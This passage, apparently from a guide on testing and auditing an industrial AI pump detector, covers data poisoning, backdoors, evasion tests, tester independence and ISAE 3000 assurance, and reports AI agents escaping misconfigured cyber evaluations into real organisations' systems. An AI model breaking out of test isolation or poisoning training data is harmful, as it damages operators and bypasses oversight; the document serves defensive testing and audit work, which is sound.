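The utility reasonably wants to know exactly how slowly a false temperature has to rise to pass the screening, so that it can schedule manual readings to catch the false reading. The supplier may have sold the same screening to two hundred plants, and it has good reason not to want that rate shared.

Some of the work Feffer and colleagues reviewed includes the full red-teaming instructions, some withholds them to prevent misuse, and some mentions red teaming without describing the instructions. They recommend disclosing at least the general features of the instructions, such as their length, whether they contain examples and how much time the testers had. A plant report can similarly give the access, budget, duration and effect of an attack while leaving out the attack program and the altered records.

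*Pick Your Poison* defends publishing attack research by arguing that training pipelines already take in untrusted data, so measuring an attack does not create the danger. This is a good argument for methods already in the research literature, but a weaker one for an unfixed flaw in a named product, where the report might save an attacker months of work.

Suppliers can divide the report according to what each reader needs:

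| Part | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Anyone | The claim, threat model, budgets, worst results and omissions |
| Customer report | Operators, under a confidentiality agreement | The limits at which the detector fails, signs of an attack, and temporary protections |
| Sealed annex | Named reviewers, on the supplier's own machines | Attack programs, triggers and altered records |

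The public summary could leave out the details of a serious flaw until it is fixed, but should disclose the omission. It should also include the hash of the sealed annex so that the supplier can't quietly replace the annex after an accident, though the hash doesn't prove that the annex is complete.

Software companies often delay publishing a flaw until a fix is ready, but a plant may not be able to install the fix until its next planned shutdown, perhaps a year later. Operators should therefore hear about temporary protections within days, even if the technical details come later. For the pump, one protection would be a weekly thermometer reading, which the supplier can recommend without explaining the attack. The contract should set a date on which customers receive the details whether or not a fix exists, so a slow supplier can't keep them secret indefinitely.

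A supplier may withhold how an attack works, but it should tell the operator that the attack succeeded and what access the attacker needed. Without this information, the operator can't decide whether to keep the old inspections.

Operators have secrets as well. If a red team finds that someone could use a contractor's laptop to edit the maintenance log, the utility has no reason to send the supplier a map of its network. The supplier only needs to know that an outsider could alter, say, 5% of the labels, so that it can test the detector with that share altered. But other plants run the same detector, so the contract should require the utility to report any flaw in the detector itself to the supplier, and the supplier to warn its other customers.

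## Who should carry out the tests

Whoever tests the pump detector needs some confidential information from both the supplier and the utility, though neither of them needs the other's. The tester should also understand machine learning and pumps, and preferably shouldn't lose money if the detector fails. None of the usual candidates meets all these conditions.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it knows | What it gains from a good result |
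|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own team | The weights, the training software and the history of the partly trained model, but little of the plant | AI well, this particular pump poorly | Sales |
| Operator's own team | Sensors, historian, maintenance log and network | The process well, AI usually less well | Fewer questions about a purchase it has already made and about its own security |
| Separate unit within either company | The same, if management makes colleagues cooperate | Often security or audit, sometimes AI | Less than the project team, though the same employer pays it |
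| Outside security firm | Whatever the contract allows | Breaking into networks; AI in some firms | Repeat business from whoever hired it |
| Accredited laboratory | The product and documents that the client sends | Standard test methods, within the scope of its accreditation | More work from the same client |
| Public authority | Potentially everything, where the law gives it powers | Varies, with few specialists for many plants | No sales, but perhaps reluctance to fault something it approved |

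These are only tendencies. A large refinery may employ better AI engineers than its supplier.

### What insiders can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the results depend on which ones the auditors think of. A developer who knows the planned inputs can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who have the weights can calculate which change to an input would do the most damage, instead of searching for it. They can also attack the values inside the network directly, which makes some failures, including backdoors, easier to find.

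Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a system was developed and deployed, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. One of its uses is to investigate data poisoning. A poisoning test on the pump detector requires this access. Someone limited to querying the finished detector can only test evasion and look for a backdoor, and is unlikely to find one.

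Access to inputs and outputs is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice, whatever is inside it. For example, a supplier might by mistake give the testers one version of the detector and install another. Running a few hundred recorded faults through both and comparing the outputs would be an easy way to notice.

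Insiders also know how to get the most out of their own model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more if it had known more about METR's approach. As the audited company, Anthropic isn't neutral, but its claim is plausible. An outsider who sets the pump detector's learning rate wrongly may report that an attack failed when a competent attacker would have succeeded. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers answer auditors' specific requests for help in good faith, but they warn that a developer who can influence an audit at will undermines the audit's independence. A log of each request and answer, attached to the report, would let readers judge how much the developer influenced the audit.

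### What outsiders add

A poisoning test has no natural end. A supplier's engineer who finds nothing after altering 0.5% of the archive can try 1%, write a second attack program, or stop. If the product launches next week, the engineer has a reason to stop, and the report can be too favourable even if nobody lies. An operator whose threat model includes the engineer who exports the historian's records shouldn't have that engineer test whether she could poison them.

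An outside tester is only partly free of these pressures. Casper and colleagues describe companies shopping for lenient auditors, which can make audits progressively less rigorous. A firm that hopes to test the supplier's next product has a reason to report favourable results, even if it owns no shares in the supplier. It may also have a reason to report alarming ones, if they would help it sell more work.

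Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade independence from 0 to 3. For control of the auditor, the grades are:

- 0 for self-review
- 1 for a second team in the same reporting line
- 2 for a separate organisation paid by the company under audit
- 3 for an auditor appointed and paid by somebody else, with enforceable rights of access

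Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the evidence by who could have altered it, and the auditor's tools by how much they share with the audited system. The overall grade is the lowest of the grades for control, evidence and tools. If an outside firm has grade 2 for control but relies on logs the supplier could have edited, it gets 1 for evidence and so at most 1 overall. They designed this scale for audits of AI agents and consider a conventional audit enough for simple classifiers. The lowest-grade rule still seems a sensible check on a plant report that emphasizes its use of an outside tester.

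Their argument about shared tools applies to plants too, where the shared tool may well be a simulator. Suppose that the supplier's simulator hides a share c of the detector's weaknesses from everyone who uses it, and that each team using it independently misses a share q of the rest. If k teams use it, the share of weaknesses that all of them miss is

c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

With c = 0.4 and q = 0.25, one team misses 55% of the weaknesses, and two teams using the same simulator miss 44%. Adding more teams with that simulator can't reduce the share below 40%. If the supplier's team is joined by an equally fallible team with its own simulator and unrelated blind spots, the two miss only about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). These numbers are invented, and the 30% is optimistic because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, reviewers who share nothing still tend to miss the same hard cases. Even so, an outside firm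 that borrows the supplier's simulator and attack programs probably adds much less than one that brings its own.

### Why poisoning often needs a joint test

Few teams have all the necessary skills. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. The real gap may be smaller, because commercial teams publish little, but a buyer should still ask who will do the work and what they have attacked before. The team also needs a process engineer, because neither kind of red team can be expected to know how plant equipment behaves, such as a worn bearing.

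Data is the other obstacle. The supplier knows how its training software screens and weights records, but its demonstration archive comes from other pumps, with different wear and seasonal conditions. The utility has the sensors, the data historian and the maintenance log, but may not know what the supplier's software does with their data. If the supplier tests alone, it runs its real training process on data that doesn't represent the utility's pumps, while a utility testing alone might use representative data but train the model differently from the supplier.

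A joint test could avoid this without either side giving up its secrets:

1. The utility, or a red team working for it, establishes which records an attacker could alter.
2. The supplier provides a stand-in version of its training software, and the utility provides an artificial archive in the real format. The testers write and debug their attacks on these. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI audits in general.
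3. The utility's process engineer marks which altered readings a technician would notice, and works out what the pump would do if the alarm stayed silent.
4. The supplier installs the real training software on an isolated machine at the utility, beside a copy of the real archive. The testers submit their attacks to run there.
5. Both companies confirm the settings and correct factual errors. The testers alone write the conclusions.

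If an attack doesn't run properly on the real software, somebody has to look at that software or the real data to find out why. The testers can do this in a locked room at the utility under a confidentiality agreement. On-site inspections are already established for far more sensitive work. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

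### What the rules say about independence

ETSI's EN 304 223 recommends that suppliers and operators use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems. This provision uses "should", whereas the duties to test use "shall". Intertek, which sells testing, calls the provision a "notable requirement" in *ETSI establish a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI*, so a buyer who read only that summary might think outside testers were compulsory. The standard's list of definitions does not include "independent", so a supplier could reasonably argue that a separate department qualifies.

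Under the same standard, anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer. A utility that finishes the pump detector's training is therefore probably both a developer and an operator. It can't leave all of a developer's duties to the supplier, although the supplier should share its test findings.

Kumar (2026) explains in *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 SVV-4 testing* that, under IEC 62443-4-1, the product's owner is expected to carry out penetration testing. But in the project Kumar describes, which supplies software for industrial systems, the testing company Bureau Veritas ran the penetration test as part of its assessment. A buyer therefore can't tell from a statement that a product meets the standard whether an outsider did the penetration testing. An evaluator's report may include this information, because the IEC's newer method for evaluating industrial components (IEC, 2025) has a clause on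 "independence of activities" directly after the one on security test reports.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity, with no outside body involved. A water utility's safety detector could therefore be high-risk and still reach the market on the supplier's own assessment.

The EU Machinery Regulation is stricter, but only for some machines. It requires outside assessment for six categories, according to a European Parliament summary, and two of these concern AI. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in, although the outside body assesses only those systems. Manufacturers can assess most other products themselves, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

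The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only models that keep learning after delivery or also those whose parameters are fixed after training, as most deployed models' are. A camera that stops a press when it sees a hand, and that the factory retrains every month, looks like a strong candidate for outside assessment. If the factory never retrains the camera, it is unclear whether the requirement applies. A detector that only advises on bearing replacement ensures no safety function, so it would be exempt under either reading. As adopted in 2023, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the Digital Omnibus has since amended it, so manufacturers should check the current text. They should also ask the outside body which attacks it will try, because the rule determines only who assesses the product.

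CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask vendors for proof of regular security audits. A certificate alone is weak proof, so the operator should also ask who did the audit, who paid for it, and whether it included the training data.

Illinois and California have 2026 laws on AI audits, but both are aimed at AI developers. They may not cover a company that trains small detectors for pumps, depending on how each law defines a developer. An industrial buyer is safer writing the audit it wants into the contract.

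### Payment, reporting lines and firms with several roles

Customers often want one firm to do everything. TÜV AUSTRIA offers IEC 62443 clients consulting, help with implementation, penetration testing and independent third-party proof, and advertises this as "Security from a single source". This is convenient, and a firm that already knows the plant wastes less time. But if the firm's consultants designed the screening of the pump's training data, its testers would have to report any failures in their colleagues' work. Customers can fairly ask TÜV AUSTRIA, or any firm with a similar range of services, whether it separates these teams.

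Accreditation is of limited help because it covers only particular methods, which may not include the test a buyer needs. RISE, a Swedish test institute, uses accredited methods for its IEC 62443 evaluation and offers penetration testing as a separate service. A buyer who wants a poisoning test from an accredited laboratory should check that the accreditation covers that test, since at present such coverage seems unlikely.

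A test report could open by declaring the testers' conflicts of interest, such as their other contracts with the supplier and the operator over the past three years, because a declared conflict is easier to deal with than a hidden one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a declaration. It recommends standards for AI red-teaming and audits, and three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. The paper states that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. The peer reviewers received that statement before they began and had to judge whether the conflict might have influenced the results.

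*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond disclosure and proposes standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs, and new ways of paying auditors. The proposals are meant for companies that build the most capable AI models, but most would also work for a pump detector. The simplest change is for the utility to choose the tester, pay a fixed fee regardless of the result, and recover the cost from the supplier through the purchase price. This removes the supplier's influence over the choice, but the utility still has its own interest in a test that finds few problems. If the utility also wants a thorough test of its own network, its board, not the manager who runs that network, should hire the tester.

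Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes reporting rules for red teams that examine a company's AI strategy. The proposal comes from a consultancy and nobody has tested it in practice, but several of the rules suit a plant:

- The team doesn't report to the person whose project it is examining.
- Management can't narrow the scope after commissioning the work.
- Management may correct factual errors but may not delete or soften findings.
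- The team can report a refusal of access as a finding.
- The team has no financial interest in what the company does next.

The last rule would stop a firm from finding a weakness in the pump detector and then selling the repair. That may be too strict for a small utility that knows only one competent firm. In that case, someone else should at least carry out the retest.

### Rules of engagement near a live plant

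Rules of engagement are the written agreement between a red team and its host on what the team may do. According to Sinha and colleagues, in conventional cybersecurity these rules set the scope and threat model, forbid actions that could cause accidental damage, protect good-faith testers from legal trouble, and specify when the team may publish. The host also promises to receive the findings and work on them.

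For a plant test like that of the pump detector, the rules should also name the controllers and safety systems that nobody may touch, and the operator on shift who can stop the exercise at any time without giving a reason. They should specify who knows that a test is under way. If nobody in the control room knows, the team can measure whether staff notice the attack, but staff may respond to a false alarm by shutting down a healthy pump. A reasonable compromise is to tell only the shift supervisor. Afterwards, the team must give the utility a list of every account, file and altered record it created, so that the utility can remove them.

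A test can unintentionally affect systems outside its boundaries. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. That month, OpenAI's AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cyber evaluation. In its August report on that incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

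These were highly capable models with instructions to attack something, and a script that alters pump records won't behave like that. But red teams now use AI agents as tools, and an agent told to reach "the historian" could find the live one as easily as the copy. In both incidents, people had relied on isolation that failed. A utility should therefore check the isolation before the exercise by trying to reach the internet and the live controllers from the test machines. Near a running process, unplugging the network cable is better than relying on a firewall rule. The test machines should hold no working passwords for the real plant, and somebody outside the red team should monitor their traffic.

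Much of this work is safest before the equipment goes live, when a mistake can't stop production. Secura, a security company, offers checks and penetration tests before a system ships or goes into service. However, testers can't run the poisoning test until the utility's own archive is available.

### Dividing the work by risk

Outside testing costs money and specialists are scarce, so operators should use it where a wrong output could do the most harm even after the plant's other safeguards have acted. The AI's sophistication is a poor guide to that harm, so a simple statistical detector on a dam gate deserves more scrutiny than a large vision model that sorts biscuits.

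| Remaining harm | Example | Who should test |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cost | A camera that rejects dented tins | The supplier's team, with the operator repeating a few tests on its own data |
| Lost production or expensive damage | The pump detector, with a separate temperature trip | A joint poisoning test, led by somebody outside both project teams, and an outside red team at installation and after major network changes |
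| Injury, or loss of an essential service | A detector that must stop a machine, with no independent trip behind it | An outside firm chosen by the operator for the joint test and the red team, plus an accredited laboratory for the safety function |
| Many deaths | Dam gates or a reactor | The same, with a public authority that appoints the testers or witnesses the tests, and has a legal right to see everything |

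The supplier's own team should test at every level, since it can repeat a test overnight and fix what it finds before anyone else is involved. From the second level upwards, other testers can start from its results but still need to do their own work. Public authorities probably don't have the staff to test at more than the last level, but they could help testers at the other levels by running blind trials of scanners, as NIST did for TrojAI.

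A utility with two engineers can't organise a joint test alone. If twenty utilities use the same pump detector, they could together hire one firm to examine the supplier's model and training software, and each pay separately only for a short test on its own archive. A supplier is also less likely to refuse access to twenty customers than to one. But all twenty would miss any problems that firm missed, so they should change firms every few years and occasionally have a second firm repeat part of the work without seeing the first firm's results.

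## How auditors judge whether the scope was adequate

However the supplier and the utility divide the testing, an auditor who took no part in it has to decide from the report whether the testers looked in enough places and tried hard enough. The auditor can't repeat weeks of attacks, and the AI security standards published so far don't seem to include a procedure for judging a poisoning test.

Accountants have a more general method for giving an opinion on somebody else's claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the international auditing standards board IAASB, covers almost any claim, such as one about a company's sustainability record, except claims about past financial results. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that this standard already settles much of what the AI field keeps trying to work out again, including what makes an assurance report credible.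 BABL AI sees deciding which criteria to assess AI systems against as the hard part. It sells AI audits, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, its description fits poisoning tests well, because ISAE 3000 has rules for forming and wording an opinion but doesn't cover how to attack a pump detector.

An auditor could fill that gap with the following procedure:

1. Write down the decision that the report has to support, and the harm that would follow if the report were wrong.
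2. List every point where somebody could alter data, and mark each as tested, not tested with a reason, or missing.
3. Compare the assumed attacker with the attackers the plant faces, and the test copy with the deployed system.
4. Find out whether the attacks were strong enough to expose a weakness.
5. Check that the testers set the pass marks before they knew the results.
6. Repeat a sample of the tests.
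7. Work out what the number of trials can support, and word the opinion accordingly.

### How sure the auditor has to be

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the supplier's statement is fairly stated". For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether anything came to her attention that made her believe the statement was materially wrong. Her report must also warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

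An auditor seeking limited assurance about the pump detector might interview the testers, read their logs and check that the numbers add up. For reasonable assurance, she would probably also rerun some attacks and check that the controls protecting the test data worked. The IAASB considers that auditors can't ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, so "reasonable assurance" doesn't mean 95% statistical confidence.

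The auditor can give separate conclusions on separate parts of a claim, with different levels of assurance. This suits poisoning tests because the evidence about the attacks testers tried is usually much better than the evidence about everything else.

Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the claim has suitable criteria, which under ISAE 3000 must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that states the hours of warning and the share of the archive altered can meet this test, but "the detector is robust" is too vague. If the supplier insists on the vague wording, the auditor should normally decline to treat the job as an assurance engagement.

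### From the decision to the entry points

The same report may be good enough for one decision and not for another. If the utility plans to use the pump detector alongside its weekly bearing inspections, a missed alarm does little harm, because a technician will probably find the fault within days. If it plans to stop the inspections, a missed alarm could destroy the pump. The auditor should therefore ask what the utility will do differently once it has the report, and write the answer at the top of her file.

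Next she lists the points where somebody could alter data. She should do this before reading the testers' list, because otherwise she is likely to miss what they missed. The best way is to follow a single temperature reading from the bearing to the alarm and ask at each step who can change it. For the pump, this gives the eight points described at the start, from the sensor to the live readings. At a plant with a language-model assistant, she would also have to include the manuals.

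For each point marked "not tested, with a reason", the auditor decides whether the reason removes the risk. For example, if the supplier won't let anyone examine its partly trained model, but the utility has decided to train the whole detector from scratch, that examination is unnecessary. Under ISAE 3000, being unable to carry out a particular procedure isn't a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence another way. A point marked "missing" isn't mentioned in the report at all, which usually suggests that the testers never thought of it.

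The auditor checks the assumed attacker by comparing the threat model with evidence from the plant, such as past incidents, the list of people with remote access and the findings of any red team. Assuming an attacker weaker than the real one undermines a claim of resistance, for example if eleven people can edit the maintenance log and the threat model leaves out insiders. Assuming a stronger one does little to weaken the claim, though it may make a decent detector look bad.

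The auditor compares the test copy's file hashes with the original's, then looks for differences that hashes don't reveal, such as a wrong alarm threshold or missing data screening. If the testers used recorded data, she should also ask whether the plant would react to the false readings, as Kravchik and colleagues' simulated chemical plant did.

### A strong defence or a weak attack

When every attack fails, the auditor first looks for a positive control, a test in which the attack should succeed. The simplest is to run the attack on an unprotected copy, which any report should include. For the pump, the testers would switch off the data screening and check that their gradual drift delays the alarm.

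An unprotected copy is easier to attack than the real system, so an attack can succeed against the copy and still be useless against the real system. Suppose the screening software rounds every temperature to a whole degree. An attack program that searches in steps of a hundredth of a degree will detect no effect and stop, although a step of one degree would have worked. The unprotected copy doesn't round temperatures, so the program succeeds there and the attack appears sound.

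Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a harder control to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. They retrain only the last layer of the defended network so that at least one input within the attacker's limits is certain to fool it, then run the original attack. If the attack can't find such an input, its failure against the real defence is not evidence that the defence works. They also try the same number of random guesses, because a control that guesswork can pass is too easy.

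The researchers applied this control to the published evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences for image models, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers showed that stronger attacks break the other two. Failing the control doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but in this sample every defence whose evaluation failed could be broken.

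Some defences add a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, much as a plant's screening rejects suspicious records. An attack that ignores the filter might still pass the control if the filter rejects very little. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a second control that reverses the filter's verdict, so the attack must find an input that the filter rejects. An attack that passes only one of the two controls has not properly accounted for the filter.

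These controls are for evasion, but an auditor could ask for something similar in a poisoning test. An engineer outside the test team would exempt one sensor from the data screening in the test copy, without telling the testers which one. If the testers don't find the exemption in their usual three weeks, their failure to get past the full screening is also weak evidence that the screening works.

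Auditors can also check the attack's own logs for signs that it went wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six such signs, all for attacks that calculate which small change to the input would help most. The examples in the table are adapted to the pump detector.

| Sign | What happened | How it could arise with the pump detector |
|---|---|---|
| No usable direction | The calculation returned zero or an error | The detector is an isolation forest, which splits data at fixed values, so most tiny changes do nothing |
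| Unstable answers | Tiny random changes made the results jump about | The detector adds random noise to its inputs |
| Discarded success | The program found false readings that worked, then returned later ones that didn't | The program saves only its last attempt |
| Stopped too early | The attack was still improving when it ended | The testers limited the number of steps to save time |
| Success on a stand-in only | The false readings fooled the practice model but not the real one | The testers practised without the data screening |
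| Failure without limits | The attack failed even when it could change the readings as much as it liked | The program got stuck, since it could simply have sent readings from a healthy pump |

To save work, Pintor and colleagues check for the first two signs on about ten inputs before running the full attack, because either sign would make it pointless. They check for the next three afterwards, and for the last one only if the attack still fails and nothing else explains the failure.

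Repairing the faults in the attacks sharply lowered the models' measured accuracy. One defended image model fell from 95% under its original test to 1% after the repair. Another fell from 48% to zero when the researchers let the attack take 100 steps instead of 10. The four most widely used attack libraries of the time all had the discarded-success fault, so a tester could have introduced it just by installing standard software. An auditor shouldn't treat the use of a well-known tool as evidence that the attack worked properly.

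Two evaluations that the researchers considered sound showed none of the signs, which suggests that the signs don't appear in every evaluation. But Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still be possible when a log shows none of them. Their experiments covered evasion of image, audio and malware models. Back-gradient optimisation, one of the two poisoning programs that Kravchik and colleagues used, relies on similar calculations, so most of the signs probably apply to it too, but they mean little for a red team that mainly tries passwords.

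The auditor also has to decide whether the attacks were adaptive. Pintor and colleagues observe that this judgement has mostly been subjective. For each protection in the system, the auditor can ask what the testers changed in their attack because of it. If the utility screens out extreme values and the testers can't name anything they did about that, the attack wasn't adaptive, even if they called it adaptive in the report.

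To judge whether the testers put in enough effort, the auditor can ask for a chart of the best attack result so far against the hours spent. If the curve was still rising on the last day, the testers stopped too soon. A curve that had been flat for a week is better evidence of adequate effort, though the team may just have run out of ideas. To account for variation between random seeds, the auditor also checks that the attacked models differ from the clean ones by more than the clean ones differ among themselves. Otherwise there isn't much support for concluding that the attack either worked or failed.

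### Pass marks and repeat runs

A supplier that sees its test results before setting the pass mark can usually choose one that the results meet. If the detector gave five hours' warning in most runs, for example, a requirement of "at least four hours" may seem sensible. Article 9 of the AI Act rules this out for high-risk systems, but the auditor still has to check that the pass mark was set before testing.

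A dated test plan is the obvious evidence, if someone other than the supplier has held a copy since before the first run. The testers can also give the utility a hash of the plan, which commits them to its contents without revealing them. The auditor compares the plan with the report line by line, looking for missing budgets, changed targets and runs labelled "preliminary" that went badly. A quick check is to count the trained models on the test machine. If the report describes 60 runs and the machine holds 85 models, the other 25 need an explanation.

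Testers sometimes have good reason to change the plan. A tester who discovers on the second day that the planned attack can't work should switch to a better one. The report just has to give the original plan, the change and the reason.

ISAE 3000 lists re-performance among an auditor's ordinary procedures and treats evidence she obtains directly as more reliable than evidence she gets by asking. The pump detector trains in minutes, so she can reasonably rerun every test overnight. For a large camera model, she has to select only some of the runs, and she should select them herself. The most useful runs are those the conclusion depends on, such as the ones at the highest budget the detector withstood.

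An auditor can repeat a test with the same seed and the same false records to check whether the testers reported honestly and documented the test properly, since the result should be nearly the same. Repeating it with a new seed and newly made false records checks whether the result depended on luck. An auditor with time for ten runs might do three exact repeats and seven with new seeds and false records.

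### What a row of failures proves

The formula for missing false records in a random sample also works for failed attacks. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that a row of failures leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 9.5% for 30 trials and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close enough estimate for most purposes. The table also gives the figure when one attack succeeds.

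| Independent trials | Success rate still possible if none succeeded | If one succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The risk from a 9.5% rate accumulates because the utility retrains the detector every month and a patient attacker can try each time. Twelve independent attempts at 9.5% would give about a 70% chance of at least one success in a year. At 1%, the chance would be about 11%. The auditor should therefore ask how many attempts an attacker could make before anybody noticed, and judge the number of trials against that.

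The trials also have to be independent. If the testers made six sets of false records and tried each with five seeds, they would have 30 runs, but the five runs that use the same set may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case there are only six independent trials, and the success rate could be as high as 39%.

The larger limitation is that the figure applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled, however many trials they ran. An auditor would learn nothing about gradual drift from 300 runs with mislabelled records. Attackers look for a method that works rather than picking one at random, so an auditor with a fixed budget should usually prefer 30 trials each of ten different attacks to 300 trials of one.

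### Relying on a specialist

Few auditors can tell whether an attack program got stuck, and fewer also know how fast a bearing heats up. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor use a specialist, but she must check the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field to agree what the work should cover, and judge whether the finished work is adequate, including its assumptions and source data. She remains solely responsible for the opinion, so she can't blame the specialist in her report if he overlooks an obvious attack.

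The people who attacked the pump detector can't normally serve as the auditor's specialists. The IAASB suggests that there may be no adequate safeguard when, for example, an expert played a significant part in preparing the information under audit. If the supplier hired the testers, they count as the supplier's experts. The auditor can still use their work as evidence after assessing their competence and objectivity.

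IAASB (2026) amended several of its standards, including ISAE 3000, in January to match new ethical requirements for using outside experts. The changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### One report under audit

In this invented example, the utility has added a check on slow temperature changes, and an outside team has retested the detector for the supplier. The utility wants to inspect the bearing monthly instead of weekly. The supplier claims that an attacker who alters up to 1% of the archive, or falsifies the live temperature readings, can prevent the detector from giving six hours' warning of an overheating bearing in at most 10% of attempts.

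The test plan was written three weeks before the first run, and its pass mark matches the one in the report. The hashes match the deployed system. With the new check switched off, gradual drift delayed the alarm in all five runs, so the attack program works on an unprotected copy. The auditor then fills in her coverage table.

| Point | Evidence in the report | Auditor's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor and cable | 30 runs of gradual drift on recorded data, no successes | Tested. The controller doesn't use the bearing temperature, so a false value wouldn't change how the pump runs |
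| Link to the supervisory system | The same 30 runs | Tested, since the false records would be the same |
| Historian | The same 30 runs, and 30 with mislabelled records, no successes | Tested |
| Export and labels | The 30 runs with mislabelled records | Tested |
| Preprocessing scripts | No poisoning test. A red team tried for five days to change the scripts and failed | Not tested, reason accepted |
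| Supplier's partly trained model | No test. The supplier refused access | Not tested, and the reason leaves the risk |
| Threshold-setting data | None | Missing |
| Live readings | 30 evasion attempts, no successes | Tested, but the attack may be weak |

The poisoning results only just pass, because after 30 failed runs of an attack its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and the limit is 10%. IAASB gives a similar example, in which an auditor finds an error rate of 9% where the criteria allow 10%, and suggests that she may need to do more work. The auditor therefore asks for 20 more runs of each attack, with new seeds and new false records. None succeeds, which lowers the highest plausible success rate to 5.8%.

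The auditor has three gaps left, and the quickest to deal with is the missing test of the threshold-setting data. At her request, the testers alter 1% of this data, and the alarm comes late in all five runs. Nobody had protected the data because nobody had thought of it as a target. The utility moves it to an offline disk, which the red team fails to reach.

Checking the tests on live readings requires a specialist. He finds in the logs that the attack was still improving in 22 of the 30 attempts when it reached its limit of 50 steps. He raises the limit to 500 and runs the attack on a copy of the detector with a planted weakness, and the attack finds it. He then repeats the 30 attempts on the real detector. They all fail again, but these failures are some evidence that the detector resists the attack, because the longer attack has been shown to find a planted weakness.

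The supplier still refuses access to its partly trained model. It offers a signed letter stating that the model contains no backdoor, but under ISAE 3000 a written statement from the audited party can't replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to get. The auditor looks for another way to address the risk and finds none, so she has a scope limitation and can't give a clean opinion on the whole claim.

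The auditor's options depend on how much of the claim the problem could affect. If the possible effects are serious but confined to one part of the claim, she gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable "except for" the matter she describes. If the problem could affect most of the claim, she disclaims, meaning she gives no opinion. Where the law allows, she can also withdraw. She gives an adverse opinion, which states that the claim is wrong, only when she has found it to be wrong, so a restriction on access alone can't lead to one.

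A backdoor would let an attacker silence the alarm at will, so the possible effect is certainly serious. But it concerns one of eight points, and it wouldn't make the measured poisoning results false. The auditor decides to qualify her opinion:

> In our opinion, the supplier's statement about poisoning is fairly stated for the model and archive identified in Annex A. With up to 1% of the archive altered, mislabelled records and gradual drift each prevented six hours' warning in no more than 10% of attempts, at 95% confidence. We did less work on the other routes, listed in Annex B, so our assurance about them is substantially lower. The supplier did not allow anyone to examine its pre-trained model, which could contain a backdoor. Except for the possible effects of this restriction, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that an attacker could use those routes to prevent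 a timely warning in more than 10% of attempts. We give no opinion on models that the utility trains after this one.

Another auditor might have disclaimed the second paragraph altogether because the supplier's model affects every alarm the detector gives. ISAE 3000 leaves this to professional judgement. If the supplier had also withheld the attack logs, the auditor couldn't have told whether any of the attacks worked properly, and a disclaimer of the whole claim would have been hard to avoid.

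The utility can keep the weekly inspections, press the supplier for access, or train the detector from scratch and have the new model tested, so that it no longer relies on the supplier's weights. It shouldn't cut the inspections based on the first paragraph without reading the second.

A buyer should also check that the opinion claims full compliance with ISAE 3000. The IAASB considers loose wording such as "by reference to ISAE 3000" potentially misleading. Someone who isn't an accountant can use the standard, but has to meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as an accountant's.

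### Fixed checklists or case-by-case judgement

The main argument for fixed checklists is that two competent auditors could disagree about the pump report. If every auditor applies the same list, a buyer can compare suppliers, a small utility doesn't need to know which auditors are strict, and a supplier can't easily persuade an auditor to skip a test.

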